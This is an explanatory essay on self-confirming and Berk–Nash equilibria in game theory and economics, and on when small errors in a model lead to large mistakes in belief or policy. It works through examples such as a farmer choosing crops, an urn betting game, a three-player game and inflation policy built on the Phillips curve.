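# Self-confirming equilibria and robustness to small model misspecification

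## What is a self-confirming equilibrium, and what counts as a small error in a model?

A self-confirming equilibrium is a concept from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people do. It is a settled pattern of behaviour in which everyone does what is best given their own beliefs and observes nothing that contradicts those beliefs. The beliefs can still be false, because people get very little evidence about the actions they avoid.

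The idea goes back to 1973, when the economist Frank Hahn proposed that an economy is in equilibrium once people have stopped learning, meaning that new data no longer lead anyone to revise their theory. Pierpaolo Battigalli developed a version for games in a 1987 thesis at Bocconi University, and *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) gave the concept its present name and definition. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016) extended the approach to people who do not include the true model of the world among those they consider possible.

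The models people act on are nearly always slightly wrong. In some settings, economists can prove that a small error does only a little harm. In others, even an arbitrarily small error is enough to produce a completely mistaken belief.

### A farmer with two crops

Suppose a farmer plants one crop each year, either a familiar one that always earns 3 or an untried one that earns 10 in a good year and 0 in a bad year. Half of all years are good, so the untried crop earns 5 on average. The farmer thinks only one year in five is good, which would make the average 2, so she plants the familiar crop.

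An action is a *best response* to a belief if no other action has a higher expected payoff under that belief. Write π(a, y) for the payoff when action a has the result y, and μ for the belief. Then a is a best response when

E_μ[π(a, Y)] ≥ E_μ[π(a′, Y)] for every alternative a′.

The farmer passes this test, since 3 is more than 2.

In a *Nash equilibrium*, each player's strategy is a best response to what the others actually do. Players' beliefs must be correct about everything that affects their choices, including the results of moves that nobody makes. A single farmer with no opponents must therefore choose the crop that is actually best. Planting the familiar crop is not a Nash equilibrium, because it earns 3 and the other crop would earn 5.

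In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player still best-responds to their beliefs, but those beliefs need to be correct only *on-path*, meaning in the situations that current behaviour brings about. Beliefs about *off-path* situations, which current behaviour never brings about, can be anything. Formally, each player's strategy is optimal under some believed distribution of results Q̂, and Q̂(· | a) equals the true distribution Q(· | a) for every action a that the player takes with positive probability. The farmer meets both conditions. She expects 3 from the familiar crop and gets 3. Her one mistake is about a crop she never sees growing, and it lowers her payoff by 2 a year for as long as she farms.

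In Fudenberg and Levine's definition, beliefs are about how opponents play. The farmer example fits this definition if a good year is one in which a neighbour chooses to help harvest the new crop. Esponda and Pouzo's version allows beliefs about any consequence of an action, so the example fits it unchanged. *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) constructs a public policy example with the same structure, in which an international agency keeps a policy worth 3.3 per country because its data suggest that the alternative is worth 0, although adopting the alternative everywhere would yield 4.

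A *self-confirming prediction* is a related idea, though it goes wrong in a different way. A forecaster announces a number, people react to it, and the number comes true. Let the *response map* f give the outcome f(x) that follows when the forecaster announces x. Its slope measures how strongly the outcome responds to the forecast. A forecast x* is self-confirming when f(x*) = x*, so x* is a fixed point of f. Suppose a farm adviser announces the probability that our farmer will switch crops next year, and she takes any figure of one half or more as a hint that the new crop is good. Then f(x) is 0 when x is below one half and 1 otherwise. Forecasts of 0 and 1 are both self-confirming, because she will keep her crop if the adviser announces 0 and switch if the adviser announces 1.

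Unlike the farmer's belief about the crop, which is false but looks right to her, the adviser's forecast is right. The worry is that a quite different forecast would have been right too. Kenneth Arrow and Jerry Green studied a similar problem in unpublished notes from 1973. According to Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, Arrow and Green asked when the whole distribution of outcomes that people anticipate, not just the average, can match the distribution that occurs, and whether learning would lead to such a match from a different starting point.

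### Missing data and a wrong model

So far the farmer has lacked only evidence, because the truth was among her hypotheses. Suppose she thinks the untried crop's success rate is either 20% or 50%, and gives the higher rate a one-in-ten chance. She then expects the crop to be worth 2.3, so she doesn't plant it. If someone paid her to plant it anyway, about seven years of typical results would raise her estimate enough for her to keep planting it unpaid.

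Now suppose she considers only two rates possible, 20% and 25%. Her model is then a *misspecified model*, meaning a set of hypotheses that does not contain the true process. Paying her to experiment no longer works. After growing the untried crop for a century and seeing fifty good years, she would be almost certain that the rate is 25% and the crop is worth 2.5, and she would go back to the familiar one.

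In their 2026 survey, Esponda and Pouzo stress the distinction between missing data and a wrong model. In a self-confirming equilibrium, people may have a correct model of the game and be wrong only about situations that never produce data. When their model excludes the truth, a wrong theory can be the best available account even of things they see every day. The distinction matters in practice because more evidence fixes missing data but may not help at all with a wrong model.

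To say which wrong theory is the best account, one needs a measure of fit. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of a hypothesis Q_θ from the true distribution Q is

KL(Q ‖ Q_θ) = E_Q[ log( q(Y) / q_θ(Y) ) ],

where q and q_θ are the probabilities (or densities) that the two distributions give to an observation. It measures how much less likely, on average and on a logarithmic scale, the hypothesis makes the data than the truth does. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. For a true success rate θ* and a hypothesis θ the formula becomes

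KL(θ* ‖ θ) = θ* log(θ* / θ) + (1 − θ*) log((1 − θ*) / (1 − θ)).

If the true rate is 50%, the 20% hypothesis scores 0.223 and the 25% hypothesis scores 0.144, using natural logarithms. The lower score means the 25% hypothesis fits better. The statistician Robert Berk proved in 1966 that a Bayesian's beliefs end up concentrated on whatever fits best.

Berk's theorem concerns data that arrive regardless of what anyone does. The farmer's data depend on what she plants. Esponda and Pouzo's step in 2016 was to weight the divergence by behaviour. If σ(a) is the probability with which a person takes action a, then for a single decision-maker

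K(σ, θ) = Σ_a σ(a) · KL( Q(· | a) ‖ Q_θ(· | a) ).

In a *Berk–Nash equilibrium*, each player's strategy is optimal given a belief that puts weight only on hypotheses that minimise K. If the belief were instead required to be correct, this would be the definition of Nash equilibrium.

An action that nobody takes has σ(a) = 0, so it adds nothing to the sum. While the farmer plants only the familiar crop, every hypothesis about the other crop has K = 0, and she can believe any of them. The table shows four combinations of model, belief and choice. In each, the choice is a best response to the belief. The last column lists the definitions that the belief and the choice satisfy together.

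| Rates she considers possible | Rate she believes | Crop she plants | Belief correct about that crop? | Belief correct about both crops? | Definitions satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 50% | 50% | untried | yes | yes | Nash, self-confirming, Berk–Nash |
| 20%, 50% | 20% | familiar | yes | no | self-confirming, Berk–Nash |
| 20%, 25% | 25% | familiar | yes | no | self-confirming, Berk–Nash |
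| 20%, 35% | 35% | untried | no | no | Berk–Nash |

In the bottom row, the farmer plants the better crop, so her choice is consistent with a Nash equilibrium, but her belief is not. She sees a good harvest every other year but thinks the rate is 35%, because her model allows no better estimate. The two middle rows look the same to an outside observer, who would need an experiment to tell them apart.

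Esponda and Pouzo also proved that if a player's model contains the truth, every Berk–Nash equilibrium is a self-confirming equilibrium. If the data also determine a single prediction for every action, including actions that nobody takes, it is a Nash equilibrium. This second condition is *identification*, which means that the available data can distinguish between competing hypotheses. The farmer in the second row is trapped because this condition fails.

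A model "contains the truth" here if one of its hypotheses predicts the right distribution of results for each action, even if the model gets the mechanism wrong. In one example, a government thinks unemployment depends on inflation, when in fact it depends only on inflation that the public did not expect. But for any fixed public expectation, some intercept and slope in the government's equation reproduce the unemployment figures exactly at every inflation rate it might choose. The model therefore counts as correctly specified, and the government ends up with the same policy as one that understood the economy.

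### Small errors and large effects

"Small error" can mean at least three things in this literature, and results that hold for one need not hold for another.

The error may lie in the response map, in which case it is small if the forecaster's map stays within some small distance ε of the true one at every possible announcement. A small error in a parameter of the map can violate this condition. If an adviser puts the farmer's tipping point at 0.49 instead of 0.50, he is off by only 0.01, but at an announcement of 0.495 he expects the farmer to switch with certainty, and the farmer does not.

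A small error in a model may lie in the payoffs. Sometimes this means that every payoff is off by at most ε. It can also mean that the payoffs are very probably as described but have a slight chance of being quite different. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (1999) use this second meaning in *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium*. In one game they describe, a particular outcome is excluded by a strict standard of rationality, which requires optimal play even at points that a player's own plan rules out. If there is a slight chance that the payoffs are different, the outcome is no longer excluded. They concluded that the standard was too strict and based their own concept on a weaker one.

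The error may also lie in beliefs about other people or about signals, such as how many of the neighbours know something useful or how often a bad crop gets a good report. These errors are gaps between probability distributions, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is the obvious way to measure them, though it is an odd measure. It is not symmetric; the divergence of 20% from 50% is 0.223, and that of 50% from 20% is 0.193. It is also infinite whenever a hypothesis rules out something that does happen. If someone thinks a one-in-a-hundred event is impossible, the divergence is infinite even though the belief is off by only one percentage point.

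"Large effect" can also mean several things. An error can move people to a different equilibrium, so that they behave differently. It can leave them with a belief far from the truth. Or it can cause a large loss, measured against the outcome that they, or whoever designed the arrangement, intended. These effects often occur separately. If the untried crop were truly worth 3.01 and the farmer valued it at 2.99, she would plant the wrong crop every year but lose only 0.01 each time. If the familiar crop earned 6 and the untried crop were worth 5, she would lose nothing however wrong her estimate of the untried crop was, as long as it stayed below 6.

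Esponda and Pouzo's 2016 paper has a less contrived case, in which a worker doesn't notice that his tax rate rises with his income. If he assumes his next pound will be taxed at his average rate, he works too much. If he fits a straight line with an intercept to his tax bills, and income shocks are normally distributed, he works the optimal amount. He is still wrong about the tax schedule as a whole, but he has the correct slope around his own income.

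Let ε be the size of the error, and let E(ε) be the set of equilibria (or long-run beliefs, or losses) possible with an error of that size. The central question is whether everything in E(ε) comes close to something in E(0) as ε shrinks to zero, which is a form of continuity.

It does for the farmer. Suppose she considers only two rates possible, 20% and 50% − ε, so that her model misses the true rate of 50% by ε. If she plants the untried crop, her belief settles at 50% − ε, and as long as ε is below 20 percentage points she keeps planting it and loses nothing. If she starts out convinced that the rate is 20%, she plants the familiar crop and loses 2 a year, but this can also happen when ε is zero. The error in her model does not cause this bad equilibrium, so the loss should not be counted as an effect of misspecification. The comparison therefore has to be with every equilibrium in E(0),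 including the bad ones, and not just with the desired outcome.

After any fixed number of harvests, a tiny error in a model like hers can shift her belief only a little. But if evidence accumulates without limit while the error stays fixed, even an arbitrarily small error can shift her belief a lot.

With that order, the answer varies between models. Esponda and Pouzo consider a worker who overrates his own ability and so underrates the return to effort. As his overconfidence vanishes, his equilibrium effort approaches the level he would choose if he knew the truth. They also report a result by Takeshi Murooka and Yuichi Yamamoto on players who hold slightly wrong, fixed beliefs about a feature of the game and about what the others believe about it. Under some technical conditions, the probability that these players' beliefs stay near the truth is zero, however small the mistake.

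## How can a false belief survive unlimited data?

A false belief can last forever, even when nobody's model is wrong, if the data people collect have no bearing on it. *A framework for the analysis of self-confirming policies* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an urn of 90 balls, of which 45 are black, 35 green and 10 yellow. A gambler who doesn't know the mix repeatedly bets on a colour, and after each draw she learns only whether she has won a euro.

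Suppose she always bets on green. She wins 7 times in 18, and in the long run she becomes certain that the urn holds 35 green balls. The other 55 must be black or yellow, but when she loses, she doesn't learn which color was drawn. If she assumes they are split about evenly, she estimates that 27 or 28 are black, so green looks like the best bet. In fact, black would win half the time. She might have tried black early on, but a run of bad luck could have led her to give it up for good.

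There are 56 ways to divide the remaining balls between black and yellow, and her data fit all of them equally well. Her choice of bets causes this failure of identification, though a slightly misspecified model can cause one too. Data about one action restrict beliefs about another only if something in the model links the two. Without a link, people's beliefs can fit the data perfectly and still be wrong by any amount about the actions they avoid.

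Pessimism about an untried action lasts longer than optimism, because optimists try the action and learn what it yields. Fudenberg and Levine make this point in their paper on the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's warning that a relation estimated under one policy may not hold under another. In their example, a peasant can eat his seed, which is worth 1 to him, or plant it and harvest 4 units of corn. The ruler takes 1 unit in peacetime and all 4 in wartime, and there is war half the time. The peasant keeps 1.5 units on average, so he plants.

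An economist who studied the tax records would find that high taxes bring in 4 and low taxes bring in 1, and might recommend high taxes every year. The peasant would then stop planting, revenue would fall to zero, and the ruler would soon notice the mistake. But if the ruler wrongly believed that a good policy would ruin him, he would never adopt it, so he would never see the data that could correct him.

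### A player who never gets to move

With several players, false beliefs can produce outcomes that no Nash equilibrium allows. The standard example, by Drew Fudenberg and David Kreps, has three players. The payoffs below come from a variation by Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, as given in Fudenberg and Levine's *Learning and Equilibrium* (2009).

Player 1 moves first and either stays or leaves. If player 1 stays, player 2 stays or leaves. If both stay, the game ends and everyone gets 1. If one of them leaves, player 3 doesn't know which one it was and chooses left or right.

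| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Payoffs to players 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| stays | stays | does not move | 1, 1, 1 |
| leaves | does not move | left | 3, 0, 0 |
| leaves | does not move | right | 0, 3, x |
| stays | leaves | left | 3, 0, 0 |
| stays | leaves | right | 0, 3, y |

Suppose player 1 is sure that player 3 would go right, and player 2 is sure that player 3 would go left. Each expects to get 0 by leaving, so both stay and collect 1. Because player 3 never moves, neither of the others sees anything that contradicts their belief, however often they play, and they are in a self-confirming equilibrium.

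Their beliefs conflict, so at least one of them is wrong. To see that no Nash equilibrium has this outcome, let p be the probability that player 3 would go left. Player 1 would get 3p by leaving and player 2 would get 3(1 − p). Staying is best for both only if

3p ≤ 1 and 3(1 − p) ≤ 1.

The first condition requires p to be at most one third and the second requires it to be at least two thirds, so they cannot both hold.

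The outcome is not close to a Nash equilibrium. Player 1 would gain 3p − 1 by leaving, and player 2 would gain 2 − 3p, where a negative number is a loss. These gains add up to 1 for every p, so at least one player could gain half a unit or more. If the prize in the table were a larger number M instead of 3, the gains would add up to M − 2. With a prize of 1,000, at least one player would be giving up 499 or more in every round, and both would still see the same history as before.

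The example depends on player 3 not knowing who left. If player 3 could tell, player 3 might choose right when player 1 leaves and left when player 2 leaves. Players 1 and 2 would then both be correct to stay.

Knowing player 3's payoffs sometimes rules out the outcome. Choosing left always gives player 3 nothing, while choosing right gives x if player 1 was the one to leave and y if it was player 2. If x and y are both positive, player 3 would choose right either way. Anyone who knew these payoffs could work this out, so player 2 would leave. If x is positive and y is negative, player 3 has to guess who left. Players 1 and 2 can then each expect to be the one player 3 suspects. Dekel and colleagues found that the outcome survives in this case even when everyone knows everyone's payoffs.

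In a two-player game, the players cannot hold conflicting beliefs about a third. If each role also has a single occupant and both players know the odds of any chance events, every self-confirming equilibrium has the same outcome as some Nash equilibrium. Even so, a false belief can leave a player worse off. Fudenberg and Levine describe a government that redistributes income heavily because it thinks lower taxes would not lead people to invest more. Its payoff is 1.5, but it would get 2 if it cut taxes, because people would in fact invest. The outcome is still a Nash outcome because Nash equilibrium allows investors to plan to turn down profitable investments after a tax cut, provided the tax cut never happens.

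### Inflation and unemployment

The most influential application is to inflation policy. The *Phillips curve* is a statistical relation in which unemployment tends to be lower when inflation is higher. In the 1970s, American economists argued about whether a government could use this relation to lower unemployment by raising inflation. Thomas Sargent's 1999 book *The Conquest of American Inflation* attributes the rise and fall of US inflation to a government that kept re-estimating the curve and acting on the result.

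In a simple version of the model, unemployment is

U = u* − θ(y − x),

where y is inflation, x is the inflation the public expects, and u* is the unemployment rate when the public's expectations are correct. The number θ is the amount by which each point of unexpected inflation reduces unemployment. The government dislikes both unemployment and inflation, and wants to make U² + y² as small as possible.

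If the government could commit to an inflation rate and the public believed it, x would equal y and unemployment would be u* at every rate. The best rate would then be zero, with a loss of u*².

Now suppose the government overlooks expectations. It fits a line U = A − By to its records and treats that line as a fixed trade-off. To minimise (A − By)² + y², it sets the derivative to zero, which gives

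y = B(A − By) = BU.

Its records depend on its own policy. Inflation never turns out quite as planned, so y fluctuates around some planned rate ŷ. The public knows the plan but cannot foresee the fluctuations, so x = ŷ. The true equation becomes

U = (u* + θŷ) − θy,

which is a straight line in y with slope −θ. While the plan stays the same, expected inflation is just part of the intercept, so the regression fits perfectly although it leaves out the variable that matters most. If other shocks also affected unemployment, the government's line would still fit as well as the true equation.

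The government's estimate of B is therefore θ. On average, inflation is ŷ and unemployment is u*, so the condition y = BU gives

ŷ = θu*.

Suppose u* = 5 and θ = 1, and ignore the shocks. The fitted line is U = 10 − y. The government chooses inflation of 5, gets unemployment of 5 as predicted, and has a loss of 25 + 25 = 50. It believes that zero inflation would mean unemployment of 10 and a loss of 100. In fact, once the public expected zero inflation, unemployment would be 5 and the loss 25. With θ = 3, inflation would be 15 and the loss 250, and the line would fit just as well.

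A government could reach this point gradually, with encouraging results along the way. If the public initially expects no inflation, the fitted line is U = 5 − y. The government chooses inflation of 2.5, and unemployment falls to 2.5, as predicted. When the public comes to expect inflation of 2.5, unemployment returns to 5 and the line shifts up to U = 7.5 − y, so the government raises inflation to 3.75. Each round closes half the remaining distance between inflation and 5.

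A short trial of zero inflation would strengthen the false belief. If the government tried it for one year while the public still expected 5 percent inflation, unemployment would jump to 10 percent, as the fitted line predicts. The trial would have to last until expectations adjusted to expose the error.

A government that understood expectations but had to take them as given would also choose 5, so the false belief makes the government worse off by 25 only if it has some way to commit. A government that believes its fitted line has no reason to look for a way to commit.

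Hansen and Sargent (2001), in *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory*, contrast this kind of error with errors that are merely hard to detect. For a standard model of monetary policy and a distorted version of it, they calculate that a statistical comparison using 147 observations would pick the wrong one a quarter of the time. More data would eventually settle that question, but more data from the same policy would not settle the dispute over the Phillips curve, because the government's model fits the record as well as its critics' model does. The critics have to argue from theory or wait for an unprecedented event.

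Battigalli and colleagues work out how much a government in this position can learn. In the notation used here, they allow planned inflation to have its own effect on unemployment:

U = c − θy + kŷ.

In the example above, the truth is c = 5 and k = 1, while the government assumes k = 0. If planned inflation stays at 5, the records are enough to determine θ and the sum c + 5k = 10, but not c and k separately. Any value of k fits the data if c = 10 − 5k. Because c is also the unemployment rate the government would predict at zero planned inflation, the data are consistent with any prediction about zero inflation.

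The government can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose the trade-off is real, with U = 5 − y whatever the public expects, but the government thinks k = 1 and so believes that planned inflation does not affect unemployment. It keeps inflation at zero and sees the unemployment rate of 5 that it expected. Its loss is 25, while inflation of 2.5 would give a loss of 12.5.

Battigalli and colleagues also prove that if two policies are both self-confirming and one lets the government learn more about the true model, the more informative one is at least as good as the other. Under the more informative policy, the government learns what the other would yield, so if it still prefers its own policy, it must be right. The result applies to a single decision-maker and does not carry over to games with several players.

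### Temporary escapes

These calculations assume that the government has settled on a policy. In Sargent's 1999 model, the government instead re-estimates the Phillips curve every period. If it weights all observations equally, it converges to the high-inflation equilibrium. If it gives more weight to recent observations, it gets close to that equilibrium but repeatedly leaves it.

An escape begins when a run of shocks makes unemployment look less responsive to inflation than it is. The government concludes that inflation does little to reduce unemployment, so it lowers inflation. Expected inflation falls too, so unemployment stays near u* as inflation drops. With these new data, the trade-off looks even weaker, and the government cuts inflation further. Once inflation has settled at a low rate, most of its remaining variation comes from surprises, and the data again trace out a line with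 slope −θ. The government then believes in the trade-off again, and inflation climbs back.

In-Koo Cho, Noah Williams and Sargent analysed these dynamics more precisely in 2002. In their model, as Fudenberg and Levine describe it, the government repeatedly comes to believe too strong a version of the theory that inflation cannot reduce unemployment. It is right that planned inflation does no good, but for a while it also underestimates the effect of surprise inflation, and policy improves because this error has replaced its earlier one.

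In 2015, Cho and Kenneth Kasa studied a government that learns differently. It keeps a model until the model fails a statistical test, then picks another at random. Battigalli and colleagues report that in the very long run this government adopts a model with no trade-off, and the high-inflation equilibrium does not last. Whether the false belief survives therefore depends on how the government learns, and all three results rest on assumptions about this. In all three, the government's policy changes enough to produce new data.

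### When does experimentation work?

People could deliberately try something they think is a bad idea instead of waiting for lucky shocks. Player 1 in the three-player game could leave once to see what happens. Suppose player 1 thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that player 3 always goes left, and otherwise expects player 3 always to go right. Leaving once has an expected payoff of 0.3, compared with 1 for staying, so player 1 gives up 0.7 in expected payoff by experimenting. If player 3 does go left, player 1 will gain 2 in every later round by leaving instead of staying.

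Let δ be the *discount factor*, which is the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. If the game goes on indefinitely, the experiment is worthwhile when

0.1 × 2 × δ / (1 − δ) > 0.7,

or when δ is above about 0.78. A less patient player will never find out. Nor will a player who doesn't discount the future at all but has only three rounds left after this one, since the expected gain is then 0.6.

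This is why patience and long lives both matter in the main theorem on the subject, from *Steady State Learning and Nash Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993). In the model, players meet at random and play the same game many times over a finite life. Each player sees only what happens in their own matches, not what opponents would have done in other circumstances. New players keep arriving, so somebody is always still learning. If lives are long and players are very patient, the pattern of play comes close to a Nash equilibrium.

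The players must also accept that their beliefs could be wrong. If player 1 is certain that player 3 won't go left, she expects to gain nothing from experimenting at any discount factor. Even patient people may decline to experiment if they have *ambiguity aversion*, a preference for known odds over unknown ones.

Experimentation corrects false beliefs less reliably when they concern situations that rarely come up. Fudenberg and Levine illustrate this with players who each experiment with probability 1/t in round t. For a player who moves in every round, the expected number of experiments is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, though it is only about 14 after a million rounds. A player who moves only when someone else experiments has a 1/t² probability of experimenting in round t, so the expected number is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds 1.65. That player may stop experimenting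 before learning anything useful.

Such players also have less reason to experiment. If a player's turn comes up in only a fraction q of later rounds, the expected benefit in the calculation above is multiplied by q. With a discount factor of 0.99, experimenting is worthwhile only if the turn comes up more often than about once in 28 rounds. A patient enough player would still experiment at any fixed q, but q falls as the other players become confident and stop experimenting.

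In 2006 Fudenberg and Levine worked out the consequences for games in which each player moves at most once and sees all earlier moves. Patient players learn what happens after a single departure from normal play, which rules out outcomes that are not Nash. False beliefs about what happens after two departures can last indefinitely and can support the current outcome, because what a player does after the first departure may depend on a mistaken fear of what would follow a second.

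Small experiments can also give the wrong answer, as a one-year trial of zero inflation would. In Fudenberg and Levine's example of the international agency, if one country alone stops granting monopolies to foreign investors, it loses its investment to the other country, so the agency never sees how well the change would work if both countries made it. Battigalli and colleagues see no easy solution for governments, because large social experiments can be very expensive and small ones may reveal little about a change on a larger scale.

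Businesses are often better placed to discover that a belief is false. In Hahn's 1970s theory, firms could keep a bad price indefinitely because each one wrongly expected any change to reduce its profits. Fudenberg and Levine doubt that this would last, because firms and their rivals make small price changes all the time and inflation alters real prices even when nobody acts. Firms should therefore at least find the best price near their current one, though they may still miss a much better price further away.

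Laboratory games suggest that people lose a lot of money because they don't experiment. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither gets anything. Fudenberg and Levine distinguished between losses that players could recognise from experience and hidden losses, which they could discover only by trying something else. Proposers' hidden losses were three to five times as large as the losses responders knowingly took by rejecting offers. Subjects typically play only about ten times, and it takes several tries to learn how often people reject a given offer, so experimenting is hardly worthwhile. However, these figures measure forgone money, not beliefs, and a cautious proposer with accurate beliefs might also make a generous offer.

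Even a patient person eventually stops experimenting, because further information becomes less valuable as evidence accumulates. Esponda and Pouzo prove a related result for people whose model excludes the truth. Suppose a forward-looking person's behaviour settles down, and the hypotheses that best fit her data agree about the actions she still takes. Then her choices are also optimal for a short-sighted person with the same beliefs, and she is in a Berk–Nash equilibrium. Patience may change which equilibrium she reaches, but her model still excludes the truth.

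## When does a small error stay small?

A small error does the least harm in the setting of Berk's theorem, where the learner's actions don't affect the data. The learner comes to believe the best-fitting hypothesis, so if one hypothesis is nearly right, the learner ends up with one that fits at least as well.

Esponda and Pouzo give the example of a fair coin and a learner who thinks the probability of heads is 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. The divergences of these hypotheses from the true distribution are 0.144, 0.087, 0.020 and 0.511, so the learner's belief settles on 0.6. Each toss multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the result's probabilities under them. For 0.6 against 0.3, a head multiplies the odds by 2 and a tail multiplies them by 4/7. One head and one tail together multiply the odds by 8/7, and fifty of each multiply them by about 800. In general, the probability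 left on a worse hypothesis shrinks roughly like e^(−ρt) after t observations, where ρ is the gap between its divergence and the lowest one.

If the coin is fair and the learner considers only 0.25 and 0.75 as the probability of heads, the two divergences are equal. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.75 by 3 and each tail divides them by 3, so only the lead of heads over tails matters. That lead never settles. When heads are five ahead, a learner who began with even odds has odds of 243 to 1 in favour of 0.75. Later, tails will be five ahead and she will be just as confident of 0.25.

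Both of the learner's hypotheses are 25 percentage points off, so the error here isn't small. But when the two hypotheses fit almost equally well, a slight change in the true probability of heads determines which one the learner comes to believe. Belief settles on 0.75 if the coin lands heads 51% of the time and on 0.25 if it lands heads 49% of the time. It takes around 10,000 tosses for a bias of that size to reliably outweigh chance.

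Berk's result also requires the learner's hypotheses to allow for every outcome that can occur. If a coin has a 0.01 probability of landing heads and the learner considers only 0 and 0.5 as possible values, the first head rules out 0 and leaves her certain of 0.5, which is much further from the truth. If heads were rarer, this would still happen, but later.

People usually want to know what lies behind the frequencies they see. Suppose our farmer wants to know the fertility ω of a field, on a scale from 0 to 1. She uses a soil test that gives a poor reading with probability 0.7 − 0.4ω, but she thinks the probability is 0.71 − 0.4ω. If the true fertility is 0.5, half the readings are poor, and she settles on 0.525, the value at which her formula gives one half.

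Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2020) prove a general version in *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning*. If the true and supposed probabilities both vary continuously with the state and always fall as it rises, a small enough error in the formula leaves the long-run belief as close to the truth as desired. Because the probabilities always fall, no two states produce the same data, which makes this requirement an identification condition.

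The less informative the data are, the smaller the error has to be. If the true formula were 0.52 − 0.04ω and the farmer again overstated it by 0.01, she would settle on a fertility of 0.75 instead of 0.5. She would need a formula ten times as accurate to do as well as before.

### Learners who affect their own data

A mistake can grow when it changes what the learner does and the results seem to support it. In *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018) study a person who overrates his own ability. His team does worse than he expected, so he decides that his teammate is weak, and he takes more control. This makes the team do worse still, and he thinks even less of the teammate.

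In a simple version, average output is

a + φ − L(e − φ),

where a is his ability, φ is the teammate's quality and e is how much freedom he gives the teammate. The best choice is e = φ, and L is the output lost when the two don't match. The loss is the same in both directions, and its slope always stays below some number k that is less than 1. The true values of a and φ are both 0, but he is certain that a is Δ.

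If he believes the teammate's quality is φ, he sets e = φ and expects output of Δ + φ. He actually gets −L(φ). His belief is stable only if the two agree:

Δ + φ = −L(φ).

Let x be the amount by which he underrates the teammate, so that φ = −x. Then x = Δ + L(x), and because L(x) is at most kx,

x ≤ Δ / (1 − k).

The error in his belief therefore goes to zero as his overconfidence does, though it can be many times as large. The same factor applies to self-confirming predictions, with the slope of the response map in place of k. Heidhues and colleagues also prove that, under some regularity conditions, his belief converges to the stable one with probability 1.

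The table uses the loss function L(x) = 0.9(√(1 + x²) − 1), whose slope stays below 0.9. It compares a man who can adjust e with one who must keep it at 0, the correct level. The second man settles where x + L(x) = Δ.

| Overconfidence Δ | Error about teammate if e is fixed | Error about teammate if he chooses e | Output lost if he chooses e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.096 | 0.105 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 2.64 | 1.64 |
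| 10 | 5.7 | 91 | 81 |

Slight overconfidence does almost no damage because the loss function is nearly flat at its minimum. With Δ = 10, an overconfident agent's error about his teammate is nine times his error about himself, and being able to act on what he learns makes the error about the teammate far larger. If he starts at e = 0 with Δ = 1 and changes e only after long intervals, he underrates the teammate by 0.77 at first, then by 1.17, and eventually by 2.64. By then he predicts average output correctly and has no reason to doubt himself.

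With a steeper loss function, treating the teammate wrongly reduces output more, so he blames the teammate more and his belief becomes less accurate. Underconfidence is less dangerous. A man who underrates himself by 10 gives the teammate too much freedom, but the disappointing results push his belief about the teammate back towards the truth. He ends up overrating the teammate by 5.7 and losing 4.3 in output. The laboratory study *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* supports the theory for overconfident people. Letting biased people gather new information did not help and sometimes made matters worse.

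Feedback does not always amplify an error. In *Belief Convergence under Misspecified Learning* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2021), a monopolist sets a price p and sells ω − βp units on average. He learns about ω from his sales but believes the slope is β̂ instead of β. In the long run, he believes that ω is 2β̂ / (β̂ + β) times its true value. If he overstates the slope by 10%, he overstates ω by 4.8%, charges 4.8% too little, and loses about 0.2% of his revenue. *Convergence in models of misspecified learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2021) proves convergence for a class of problems that includes firms with a wrong model of demand.

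What protects these learners is that the truth keeps influencing what they see, whatever they do. Let q(x, ω) be the true probability of some observation when the learner takes action x and the state is ω, and let q̂ be the formula she believes. If she is certain of ω̂, she takes the action x(ω̂) that is best for it. Unless ω̂ is at the edge of the possible range, she can go on believing it only if

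q(x(ω̂), ω) = q̂(x(ω̂), ω̂).

The true state ω appears on the left side of the equation. When her formula is correct and the data identify the state under every action, the only solution is ω̂ = ω. Frick and colleagues show that under mild conditions a slight change to q̂ moves the solution only slightly.

### Equilibria that disappear

Many games have several equilibria even when everyone's model is correct. With a small error, every equilibrium is still close to at least one of these, provided that the game has finitely many players and actions, the fit of each hypothesis varies continuously, and no hypothesis rules out something that happens.

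If the errors in a sequence of models shrink to zero, and Berk–Nash equilibria chosen one from each model approach a limit, that limit is an equilibrium of the correct model. In each of the chosen equilibria, no other action has a higher expected payoff and no other hypothesis fits better. These conditions are "at least as good as" inequalities between quantities that vary continuously, so if they hold all along the sequence, they also hold at the limit.

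Mathematicians call this property a *closed graph*. Strategies are lists of probabilities, so every infinite sequence of them has a subsequence that approaches a limit. Therefore, when ε is small, every equilibrium in E(ε) is close to one in E(0). If the correct model is also identified, Esponda and Pouzo's result implies that E(0) contains only Nash equilibria, so the equilibria of nearly correct models are close to Nash equilibria.

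The guarantee does not hold in reverse, because an equilibrium of the correct model may have no equilibrium near it once the model contains an error, however small. Suppose the untried crop succeeds 30% of the time, so that it earns 3 on average, the same as the familiar crop. A farmer who knows this may plant either one. If she is sure the rate is 29.9%, she will plant only the familiar crop, so the equilibrium in which she plants the untried crop no longer exists. Her average earnings are the same, but a merchant who expected to sell her seed for the untried crop loses the sale.

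This can't happen to a *strict equilibrium*, in which every player would lose by switching to any other action. A finite game has finitely many possible switches, so there is a smallest loss, m. If every payoff changes by less than m/2, the difference in payoff between any two actions changes by less than m, so each player's action is still the best one and the equilibrium doesn't change. If the untried crop is worth 5 and the familiar one 3, m is 2, and the farmer can misjudge the value of each crop by almost 1 without changing her choice.

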